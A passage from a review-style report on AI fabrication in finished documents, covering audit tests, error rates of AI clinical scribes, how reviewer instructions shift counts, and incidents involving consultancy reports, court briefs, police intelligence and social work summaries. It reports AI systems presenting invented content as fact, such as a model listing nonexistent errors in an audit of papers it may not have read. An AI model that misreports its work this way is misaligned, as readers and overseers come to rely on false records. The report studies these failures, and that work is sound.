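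Accurate data can make invented statements harder to notice, because a reader who checks only the data could trust the rest too easily. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 helped to prepare the paper. The model copied tables correctly from the result files but made three unsupported claims about the paper's structure, including a wrong description of a script's purpose. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

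### Audit, compliance and financial reports

No published experiment appears to have withheld evidence from a model writing a complete audit, compliance or financial report and then counted what it invented, though a few related experiments measure other things. This gap matters because these reports are meant to show readers what evidence supports a conclusion.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors they had planted in academic papers. Each paper had a spelling mistake, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". The model received links to the papers and had to fetch them itself.

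| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Batches of three and seven | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Six batches of eight | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the batches of eight papers, the model reported errors that none of the papers contained, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers, the supposed original wording and reasons for each one. The invented errors were of the kind it had been asked to find, so the list looked like the result of a successful audit.

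Parekh and colleagues describe this as a failure under a large workload, but acknowledge that the model may have failed to open the links. The second explanation seems more likely, because a batch of eight is hardly larger than the batch of seven, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. The workload could still have built up if all six batches shared one conversation. If the links failed, the model wrote an audit of papers it had not read. The researchers ran each test once on a free version of one model, so the result needs repeating, with the text pasted into the prompt. Searching the papers for each reported phrase would have exposed the invented ones.

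Two other studies vary the evidence but do not measure whether models invent content in a complete report. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 different sets of records about the development of financial trading strategies and measured how many of 12 required items, such as a validation report, the model located accurately. That measure would seem to count both an honest "not available" and an invented location as misses. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) shuffled the supporting evidence for audits of policy texts. It notes that a report can describe the policy correctly while citing invalid evidence, so a reviewer has to check the description and the evidence separately.

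A direct test would ask a model to write one audit report from a complete file and another from the same file with one item removed, such as the bank's confirmation of a cash balance. The standard response for human auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence is to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Researchers could count how often the model invents the missing confirmation, omits the subject, or correctly limits its opinion. The reports written from the complete file would show how often it limits its opinion without a reason.

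## Audits of AI-written clinical notes

Clinics buy AI scribes as finished products, and the makers choose the model, the instructions and the note template. Auditors either run these products on consultations or collect AI-written notes from real clinics, then check the notes.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues gave three commercial AI scribes the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. Of these, 57 were UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation, one from a detailed template and one from a short one. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

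The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 search each of the 565 notes twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute these, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 findings, which represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same one.

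In total, 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%) had at least one finding. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the three, partly because the products received the consultations in different ways.

The 31.3% figure covers more than fabrication. The findings include 143 omissions, 207 incorrect statements, such as a paracetamol dose half what the doctor had prescribed, and 181 additions, meaning content that was not in the consultation.

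### What the scribes wrote when information was missing

Several groups of findings involve information that a note normally includes but the consultation did not provide.

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |
| Telephone history written as examination | 42 | 10 | A physical examination section described a rash that the clinician could not see |
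| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that still had to be booked appeared as performed |
| Advice or negative answers that never occurred | 20 | 8 | The note recorded advice about the risks of aspirin, but the clinician had only asked whether another doctor gave it |
| Vital signs that nobody measured, or with corrupted values | 13 | 4 | A temperature that the patient took at home appeared as a clinic measurement, and as 13.7 °C instead of 37 °C |

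Invented names and sexes are the clearest examples of scribes filling in missing information. A scribe connected to a patient record would usually have these details, so Fox and colleagues recalculated the overall rate without them. It fell to 27.3%, and to 24.8% when they also excluded calendar dates that the scribes had worked out from words such as "yesterday". Neither figure is an estimate of how a connected scribe would perform, because access to a record might prevent some of the remaining errors and fail to prevent some of the excluded ones.

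Some of the invented names may be mishearings. Scribes B and C, which worked from audio, produced 83 of the 93 identity findings, and "Gemzar" could be a garbled version of a real name. Either way, nothing in the note shows the reader that the name was uncertain.

Recording an uncertain answer about an allergy as definite is more dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's reply to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues point out that this could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. If Scribe B had written "Allergies: answer unclear on recording", the doctor would have known to ask again.

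In the telephone consultation about the rash, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C wrote an examination section anyway. All 42 telephone findings came from Scribes B and C, and they represent about 13 distinct errors.

Misreporting planned tests is a different kind of mistake because the transcript contained the correct information, such as that the ECG was still to come. The consequences can be similar to those of an invented test, since a colleague may look for a result that does not exist or assume that someone has already seen it.

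#### What the counts leave out

Fox and colleagues state that they did not count how often a product flagged an unknown detail instead of inventing one. They also had no reliable record of which consultations took place remotely. Their counts therefore show that these products fill gaps, but not how often they do so when information is missing. For example, the 34 consultations with an invented identity would be 85% of the relevant cases if the name or sex was missing from 40 consultations, but about 28% if it was missing from 120.

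Scribe A's two templates provide a small test of whether a longer note leads to more errors. The detailed template had 0.447 findings per note and the short one 0.461, so length made almost no difference. But 53 of Scribe A's 128 findings were diagnoses that the clinician had stated and the scribe left out, so the total is weak evidence about whether extra headings lead the scribe to invent content. Fox and colleagues did not publish a separate comparison of invented content for the two templates.

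### How the counting rule changes the result

The reviewer's instructions affected the results more than any difference between the scribes did. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 suspected errors.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
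| Both models, strict, with a third deciding disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict instruction was strict about accepting that something was an error, so it favoured the scribes. The model had to refute a suspected error "if at all defensible" and could accept excuses such as "a normal documentation convention" and "justified clinical inference". Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, even if the matter was minor or arguable. Every error that the strict panel upheld also counted under the lenient instruction.

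The strict instruction reduced some kinds of error more than others. Across the whole audit, the panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected errors from the search for invented content, but only 8.0% from the search for history written as examination and 4.5% from the search for plans recorded as done. A reviewer can easily search a transcript for a drug's name, but deciding whether "red rash on both arms" means that a clinician saw the rash takes more judgement. Because the panel was told to refute anything defensible, it settled such doubts in the scribe's favour. The audit may therefore undercount some of the errors that matter most here.

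Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what it had decided. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors it had upheld. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples, which the panel had rated as important, to be genuine. In one of these, the patient's clinician had explained the warning signs of meningitis, and the scribe wrote as if the patient had the dangerous kind of rash. The two clinicians' judgements suggest that the panel was too forgiving, but they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any error they were shown.

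*Beyond Literal Summarization*, described earlier, reports a similar effect when comparing strict and looser rules. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2%. NHS England now requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate. These rates are of little use for comparing products unless suppliers also explain how they counted errors.

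### Rates from other audits

Audits also differ in what they count. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of these sentences and classed 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as omitted. Several of the researchers work for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe.

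A rate of 1.47% sounds far lower than one note in three, but a note contains many sentences. If each sentence has an independent chance $q$ of containing a hallucination, the chance that a note of $n$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.0147$, this is 31% for 25 sentences and 14% for 10. Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes, which would lower these figures, and Fox and colleagues also counted other kinds of error. The two results could still come from products of similar quality.

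*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, all about their own patients, and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. The errors they reported included a history of osteoporosis without any supporting evidence and a statement that a patient had diabetes. In 5.3% of the drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

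These doctors knew things that a recording would miss, which may partly explain the lower rate. If a doctor examined a patient's chest without speaking and the scribe wrote "lungs clear", the doctor would probably see nothing wrong, but a reviewer with only the transcript would count a hallucination. The doctors were also volunteers, and they usually rated the drafts from memory within a day.

The most widely reported figures come from Ontario, where a provincial agency tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results for the 20 approved vendors. Each vendor had submitted notes for the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the notes.

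- Nine of the 20 scribes made something up, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the statement "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These are shares of products, so "nine of 20" does not mean that 45% of notes contain fabrications. One bad note is enough to put a product among the nine, but a product that invents something in one note out of 50 could easily pass a test with two recordings. The vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor points out that a vendor could still have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, which would make its scribe look better than it is.

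The auditor mainly criticized how little these errors affected which vendors were approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. That depends on how carefully doctors read them. Ontario's approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note. Of the 960 Davis notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so this does not show that errors got through. Neither the Davis study nor Fox and colleagues' audit measured how many errors doctors miss when they sign notes.

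| Audit | Who judged | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Language models, strict instruction | 31.3% with any upheld error | Notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | Doctors | 1.47% with a hallucination | Sentences in notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | The doctors who saw the patients | 11.5% with a hallucination | Notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Medical evaluators | 9 of 20 with fabricated content | Products, two recordings each |

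### Comparisons with notes by people

Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration tested whether AI scribes write worse notes than people do, which the four results above don't show. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in every case.

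*AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the largest gap between AI and human notes was 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accents, one had background noise and one had both speakers wearing masks. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes did especially badly with noise and masks. Part of the gap therefore reflects how well the software recognizes speech.

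In a smaller comparison, however, AI notes scored higher overall than clinicians' notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient department, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, across 18 pairs. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

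Both comparisons used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a questionnaire that rates notes on completeness, organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy. A scribe that fills a gap with a plausible invented finding could score higher on completeness, and would lose points for accuracy only if the rater noticed. The score can therefore show which notes readers prefer, but it is a poor measure of fabrication. It can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

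#### Hallucinations in human notes

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) measured hallucinations separately, using 97 real visits from October 2024. For each visit, an AI scribe made by Suki wrote one note and a specialist doctor wrote another. Two reviewers compared the notes without knowing which was which. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes.

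The doctors had not been at the visits and wrote their notes from the same recordings and transcripts as the software. This makes the comparison fair, but the 20% is closer to an error rate for human scribes than for doctors writing about their own patients. A single doctor wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so a few individuals' habits could have changed the figure considerably.

The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy came from "hallucinated content". Some of what they marked in the doctors' notes may have been ordinary inference or a standard phrase. The 20% rate for those notes could mean that doctors often add unsupported details, or that the reviewers marked many things most doctors would accept. Either way, the AI notes did worse on the same question, by 11 percentage points. Suki employed some of the researchers, which makes a result unfavourable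 to its product more credible. The reviewers still preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%.

### When nobody mentioned the symptom

Many disagreements about error rates are about the *pertinent negative*, a symptom or sign that a note records as absent because its absence helps to rule out a disease. For a patient with chest pain, "no calf swelling" makes a blood clot in the leg less likely. The entry is correct if the patient says "no" when the doctor asks, but there is disagreement over negatives that nobody mentioned.

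*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that clinical notes routinely use standard phrases to summarise normal findings, even when nobody says them aloud, and that penalising these phrases would push models towards incomplete notes. This argument has some merit, because doctors seldom announce each normal result during an examination and are more likely to mention an abnormal one, so silence often suggests that a finding was normal.

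Ontario's evaluators took the opposite view and counted "no masses found" as a hallucination because nobody discussed it in the recording. The rules in *Beyond Literal Summarization* could classify the phrase either way. They require the judge to mark a test or procedure as hallucinated if the transcript does not mention it, and finding no masses implies that someone felt for them. But the judge works through five steps, and at the fourth it accepts any statement that counts as a "standard summary" and stops. It could therefore approve the phrase before checking whether an examination took place.

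Under Fox and colleagues' strict instruction, documentation conventions did not count as errors, but some negative statements still did. Besides the invented advice and unasked questions in the table above, the panel upheld 16 findings, from four consultations, in which a scribe recorded that there was no swelling or redness when there was. In one, the patient reported inflamed knees, the examination confirmed swelling and redness, and Scribe C wrote that the patient denied both. A scribe that routinely writes negative statements can apparently do so even when the consultation contradicts them.

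#### What an automatic negative is worth

The difference matters to the next reader. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a swollen calf, and that a doctor who checks for swelling finds 90% of the cases and never reports swelling that is not there.

| How "no calf swelling" gets into the notes | Notes with the phrase | Patients among them with a swollen calf |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor examined every patient | 910 | 10 (1.1%) |
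| A doctor examined half the patients, and the scribe added the phrase for the rest | 955 | 55 (5.8%) |
| Nobody examined anyone, and the scribe always added the phrase | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

In the last row, the phrase is true for 90% of patients but gives no information, because the risk is the same 10% as before. In the middle row, a reader who assumes that every patient was examined will estimate the risk at 1.1%, when it is about five times as high. The reader cannot tell which of the 955 notes describe a real examination.

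The argument for including normal findings by convention is strongest when the doctor nearly always performs the examination in question. Any doctor in the room would notice severe distress, so "in no acute distress" is a fairly safe default, but "no masses found" requires someone to have felt for masses. A scribe that works from audio usually cannot tell a silent examination from no examination at all, though the doctor can. If the scribe leaves the finding out or marks it for confirmation, the doctor has to add or confirm it when it is true. Including it saves typing but relies more on careful reading, because the doctor has to notice and delete it when it is false.

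Under the definition used here, a negative finding that nobody asked about or looked for is a fabrication until someone who knows confirms it. An auditor who accepts the convention of recording such negatives will report a lower fabrication rate for the same notes. Audits should therefore count these entries separately, so that readers can include or exclude them.

### What doctors documented before AI

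The convention came from human notes, and doctors have not always followed it carefully. Berdahl and colleagues' observers could confirm only about half of the examinations in emergency notes. The researchers also recorded the conversations and compared them with the *review of systems* in the notes, a list of symptoms that a doctor asks about, grouped by part of the body.

In 97 of 177 records, doctors had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. The researchers took this to mean that the doctor had covered all 14 systems. On that basis, the notes listed a median of 14 systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. Using the recordings, the researchers could confirm 755 of the 1,961 systems in the notes (38.5%). Even when they counted only systems that the doctor had listed individually, they could confirm 54.2%.

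The blanket statement also revealed little about how much a doctor had asked. Doctors who used it had discussed a median of five systems, compared with four for those who listed every system individually. When a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers chose the one that made the notes look more accurate.

The observers could not confirm examinations of 669 of the systems recorded in 180 notes, an average of 3.7 per note. A rule that flagged a note for a single unsupported examination would probably have flagged most of these notes. This does not show that doctors are worse than scribes, because the observers, most of them undergraduates, may have missed some examinations, and emergency departments differ from the consultations in Fox and colleagues' audit. But judging whether a scribe's error rate is high or low requires a human rate from the same visits, measured under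 the same rule.

Adding a human scribe made almost no difference. Scribes helped with nearly every note at one of the two hospitals and with none at the other. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examinations in notes written with a scribe and 52.8% in notes written without one.

Notes written by people also contain inaccuracies. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes from 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with transcripts. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues that patients raised, and only 21 did so for the issues that clinicians raised. Most of the notes also left something out.

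#### The part played by templates

Templates and other automatic text probably explain some of the unsupported entries. Berdahl and colleagues describe two changes that contributed. From 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare tied doctors' payments to what they documented, which rewarded long lists of body systems. Electronic records then let doctors insert the text of a complete normal examination with a template, a checkbox or a short command, or copy it from an earlier note. Copying became common in hospitals. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54–78% duplication across successive notes.

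In Berdahl and colleagues' study, unsupported examinations were more common for parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Automatic text could explain this if a template listed every body system and doctors examined what seemed relevant but left the other entries unchanged. Doctors could also have typed the extra systems by hand to meet payment rules. The researchers say they could not separate the effect of automatic text from other causes.

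Required fields can put similar pressure on people. In *Meaningless Use*, Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) discuss a New York State initiative that asks emergency staff to record each admitted patient's employment status and, where relevant, how the patient travels to work, information that has little bearing on emergency care. Guilherme and colleagues argue that busy staff are more likely to ignore such a request, or to enter something false to get through the fields quickly.

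Researchers could isolate the effect of templates by having the same doctors use two versions, one with a normal examination already filled in and one that starts blank, while observers record which examinations take place. If the filled version led to more unsupported entries, the template would be the cause. The same design would work for AI scribes, with one version that writes normal findings by default and another that leaves them for the doctor to confirm.

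Readers may also find it harder to discount text from an AI scribe than text from a template. Experienced doctors learn to give little weight to the standard normal examination that appears word for word in every note. A scribe writes new sentences for each patient and mixes real details from the conversation with invented ones. A colleague who reads that a rash was "red and raised on both forearms" has little reason to suspect that nobody looked at it.

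## Reported incidents in consulting, courts, policing and social work

Outside medicine, much of the evidence about fabrication in finished documents comes from errors that someone noticed and made public. In several cases, professionals had already reviewed the document or acted on it.

| Document | What it called for | What appeared | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review for the Australian government | Legal and academic sources | Nonexistent books and articles, and a false court quotation | An academic alerted a journalist |
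| Health staffing plan in Canada | Studies supporting its advice | Studies that nobody had carried out | A news outlet contacted the supposed authors |
| Court briefs in many countries | Earlier decisions supporting an argument | Decisions that no court had made | Judges or opposing lawyers looked for them |
| Police intelligence about football fans in the UK | Facts about the team and its supporters | A match that never took place | MPs and inspectors questioned the police |
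| Summary of a UK social worker's meeting | What the client had said | Suicidal thoughts the client never mentioned | The social worker checked the draft |

### Citations that a model had to complete

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The final report used a legal footnote style that calls for an author, title, year, publisher or journal, and often page numbers. These details are much like required fields in a form.

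In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte described how it had used AI. Near the end of the project, staff gave the full source list and the draft citations to ChatGPT and an in-house tool that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and told the tools to complete the citations according to a style guide. Reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors but missed others.

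The published report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She had written blog posts with similar titles, according to a journalist's query in correspondence that DEWR (2025) released. Another footnote gave the right author, journal, year and issue for an article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title. A model would produce this pattern if it kept the details it had and guessed the rest. But without the source list and draft citations, outsiders can't tell which details were missing and which the tools changed.

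The false quotation may have a different cause. Staff had also asked the tools to shorten a summary of a court case that Deanna Amato brought against the government. The report attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the decision. Other documents from DEWR (2025) include a journalist's finding that the judge's name was Davies, and that her order did not contain the quotation or any paragraphs with those numbers. Shortening a summary does not require a new quotation, so this looks more like a summarising error than gap-filling. The quotation could also have been in the text that staff gave the tools.

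Three days before the report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte 12 formatting corrections, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking for broken links could not reveal that they were invented.

DEWR staff later checked each reference and also found many smaller mistakes, such as a footnote that swapped the first names of two real authors. People make such mistakes without AI, so counting every faulty reference would overstate how many sources the tools invented.

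#### Whether the claims had any source

A wrong title in a citation matters less if the writer had read the real article. DEWR's table lists Deloitte's alternative to a nonexistent article about regulating behaviour through social security. The alternative has the same author, Carolyn Adams, but is about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* concluded that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". If so, the claim lacked evidence as well as a correct citation.

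Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. DEWR demanded the return of the final payment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive, a business news site, reported that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. DEWR disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. DEWR wrote that the firm had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had not mentioned generative AI.

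Deloitte (2025) acknowledged in a letter of apology that staff had not followed appropriate review processes. The case is therefore weaker evidence about careful review, although both the firm and its client still let the report through. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department published another corrected version in February 2026, after the first replacement.

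### Studies that nobody carried out

The Canadian case shows more clearly that the missing information was supporting evidence, because people named as authors in the citations explained what they had and had not studied. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a 526-page health staffing plan. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in the plan to papers that did not exist or appeared not to.

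One of these papers was cited to support the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a nursing researcher listed as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis, "nor did we ever have the financial data to do it". Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as an author of another paper, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

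The footnote for a third paper, about stress among respiratory therapists, linked to an article in the right journal but on a different subject. A reader had to open the link and compare the titles to find the error. The organisation that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper.

Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, only to "support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It is unclear from this whether staff asked the AI for evidence they did not have or for details of papers they thought existed. Either way, the writers could have said honestly that they had found no Canadian study of the costs.

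The province stood by the plan, saying the false citations did not affect the forecasting model. That may be true, but it is not evidence for the claim about retention payments. In August 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reported that the scandal had led the province to change its rules on disclosing AI use in procurement.

The provincial accounting regulator decided it could not investigate because the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, which was not registered with the regulator, and the work was not public accounting. This also makes the case poor evidence about fabrication in financial audits, which licensed auditors carry out under professional rules.

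### Court decisions that do not exist

A court brief normally supports its legal arguments with earlier decisions. A writer who cannot find one can say so, argue from general principles or drop the point. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief containing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A judge in Manhattan sanctioned them in 2023 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

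Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of similar cases. It listed 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The database generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

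Hicks notes that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Those cases show that people file invented authorities, but not that the inventions survive professional review, because no lawyer had checked the documents. The cases against lawyers are better evidence that inventions survive review.

Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that fictitious or inaccurate citations had appeared in three of the lawyer's filings.

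A corrected filing can still contain invented material. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, lawyers admitted that they had revised a brief with AI without checking its citations. They filed a corrected version the day after their opponents complained. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the errors harder to spot, because searching for the exact words would no longer settle whether the cited decision supported the argument.

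#### A case with no known cause

A nonexistent citation does not prove that anyone used AI. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief in *State v. Smith*. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the citations came from, but it removed them and the related arguments and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

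According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), another outlet, newswire.nz, noticed the case among 48 supposedly documented ones in a commercial tracker of AI incidents. The tracker accurately reported the lawyer's denial that she had used AI, but listed generative AI as the system involved. Her denial does not rule AI out, but researchers counting AI fabrications should record AI involvement in such a case as unknown.

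### Police reports and social work records

#### A football match that never took place

Before a match in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risk from supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv and recommended banning them. The police intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. According to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report*, the two clubs had never played each other, and West Ham had played the Greek team Olympiacos on the date of the supposed match.

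The chief constable of West Midlands Police repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In January 2026, he wrote to MPs that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Commsrisk, a website about communications risk, quotes an official inspector's interim report in which an interviewee says the force had used Copilot for a search. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error.

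The police have not shown that the document had to include an earlier match, and it is unclear without the prompt what Copilot was asked. An officer may have asked how Maccabi fans had behaved at their last match in Britain, which implies that there was one, or may have asked only for general background, in which case Copilot added the match without being led to it.

The ban can't be attributed to the invented match alone. Officers used the search result without confirming that the match had taken place, which they could have done from public fixture lists. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reported the chief inspector's preliminary view that confirmation bias had shaped the recommendation.

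The force suspended the tool and apologised, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). That entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", describes Copilot as having drafted the report. The inspector's account, in which Copilot was used for a search, is more reliable. The difference matters because drafting tools and search tools fail for different reasons.

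#### Background audio in a police report

Some strange entries have nothing to do with missing information. In Heber City, Utah, a police department was testing software that drafts reports from recordings when one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Gov1's *Utah PD testing AI report writing software shares comical error* explains that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The software mistook film dialogue in the recording for an account of events, and the police corrected the report.

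#### A risk that the client never mentioned

The social work case comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organisation, which interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about tools that transcribe and summarise meetings. One said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had never talked about it. The worker noticed the error while checking the draft, according to the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

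Such an entry could lead to an unnecessary intervention and remain on the client's record for years. It is unclear from the published account whether the summary had a heading for suicide risk. If it did, the tool may have invented text for that section because nobody had discussed the subject. It could also have mistranscribed a phrase or misinterpreted a remark about feeling low. Checking the audio and the template would show which explanation is correct.

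### Why the number of incidents is not an error rate

Together, these cases establish that invented entries can get past consultants, lawyers, police officers and their clients, and that the consequences can include refunds, fines and exclusion from a case. They can't show how often this happens. The number of public cases depends on four things:

$$\text{public cases} = N \times f \times d \times p$$

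Here $N$ is the number of documents written with AI, $f$ the share of them that contain a fabrication, $d$ the chance that someone detects it and $p$ the chance that a detected case becomes public. Incident databases count only the cases that become public, which is the product $N f d p$.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reported 719 cases in Charlotin's database in January, so about two-thirds of the October total were added in roughly nine months. This increase does not mean models became less reliable. If the number of briefs written with AI quadrupled, courts became twice as likely to detect a false citation, and the share of briefs with a fabrication fell by half, the number of new cases would still quadruple.

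Some invented entries are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can look up a court decision, and an opposing lawyer has a good reason to do so. Only someone who attended a private meeting, or has a recording of it, can tell whether the client mentioned suicide. Invented citations may therefore dominate incident reports even if models invent other entries just as often.

Trackers also differ in what they include. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) combines confirmed and suspected cases, while Charlotin usually requires a court finding. Their totals can't be compared directly, even for the same country.

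Tests with a known number of attempts can show how often models fabricate information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that search for sources before answering. Ontario's test of AI scribes also covered every approved vendor, including those whose notes contained no fabrication. But test results do not show how many false answers lawyers remove before filing.

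Incident reports also omit documents in which a model or its user handled missing information well. If Deloitte had written in its Canadian plan that no study of retention costs was available, a journalist would have had no false citation to investigate. To compare how often models invent information with how often they flag a gap, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of consultancy reports. They would also need the drafts and source files, because a finished report could be free of false citations either because the model flagged its gaps or because an editor removed what the model had invented.

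## Trials of ways to make models mark gaps

Developers can try to prevent fabrication by changing the prompt, checking the finished draft, having ordinary software insert the facts, or training the model. Few trials of these remedies measure both fabrication and over-flagging.

### Instructions and placeholders

The most direct remedy is to supply missing information before the model writes. Axon makes body cameras and Draft One, software that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The *Draft One User Guide* (2025) advises officers to describe aloud what they observe and decide so that the transcript includes it. A doctor could likewise say "chest clear" while listening to a patient's lungs.

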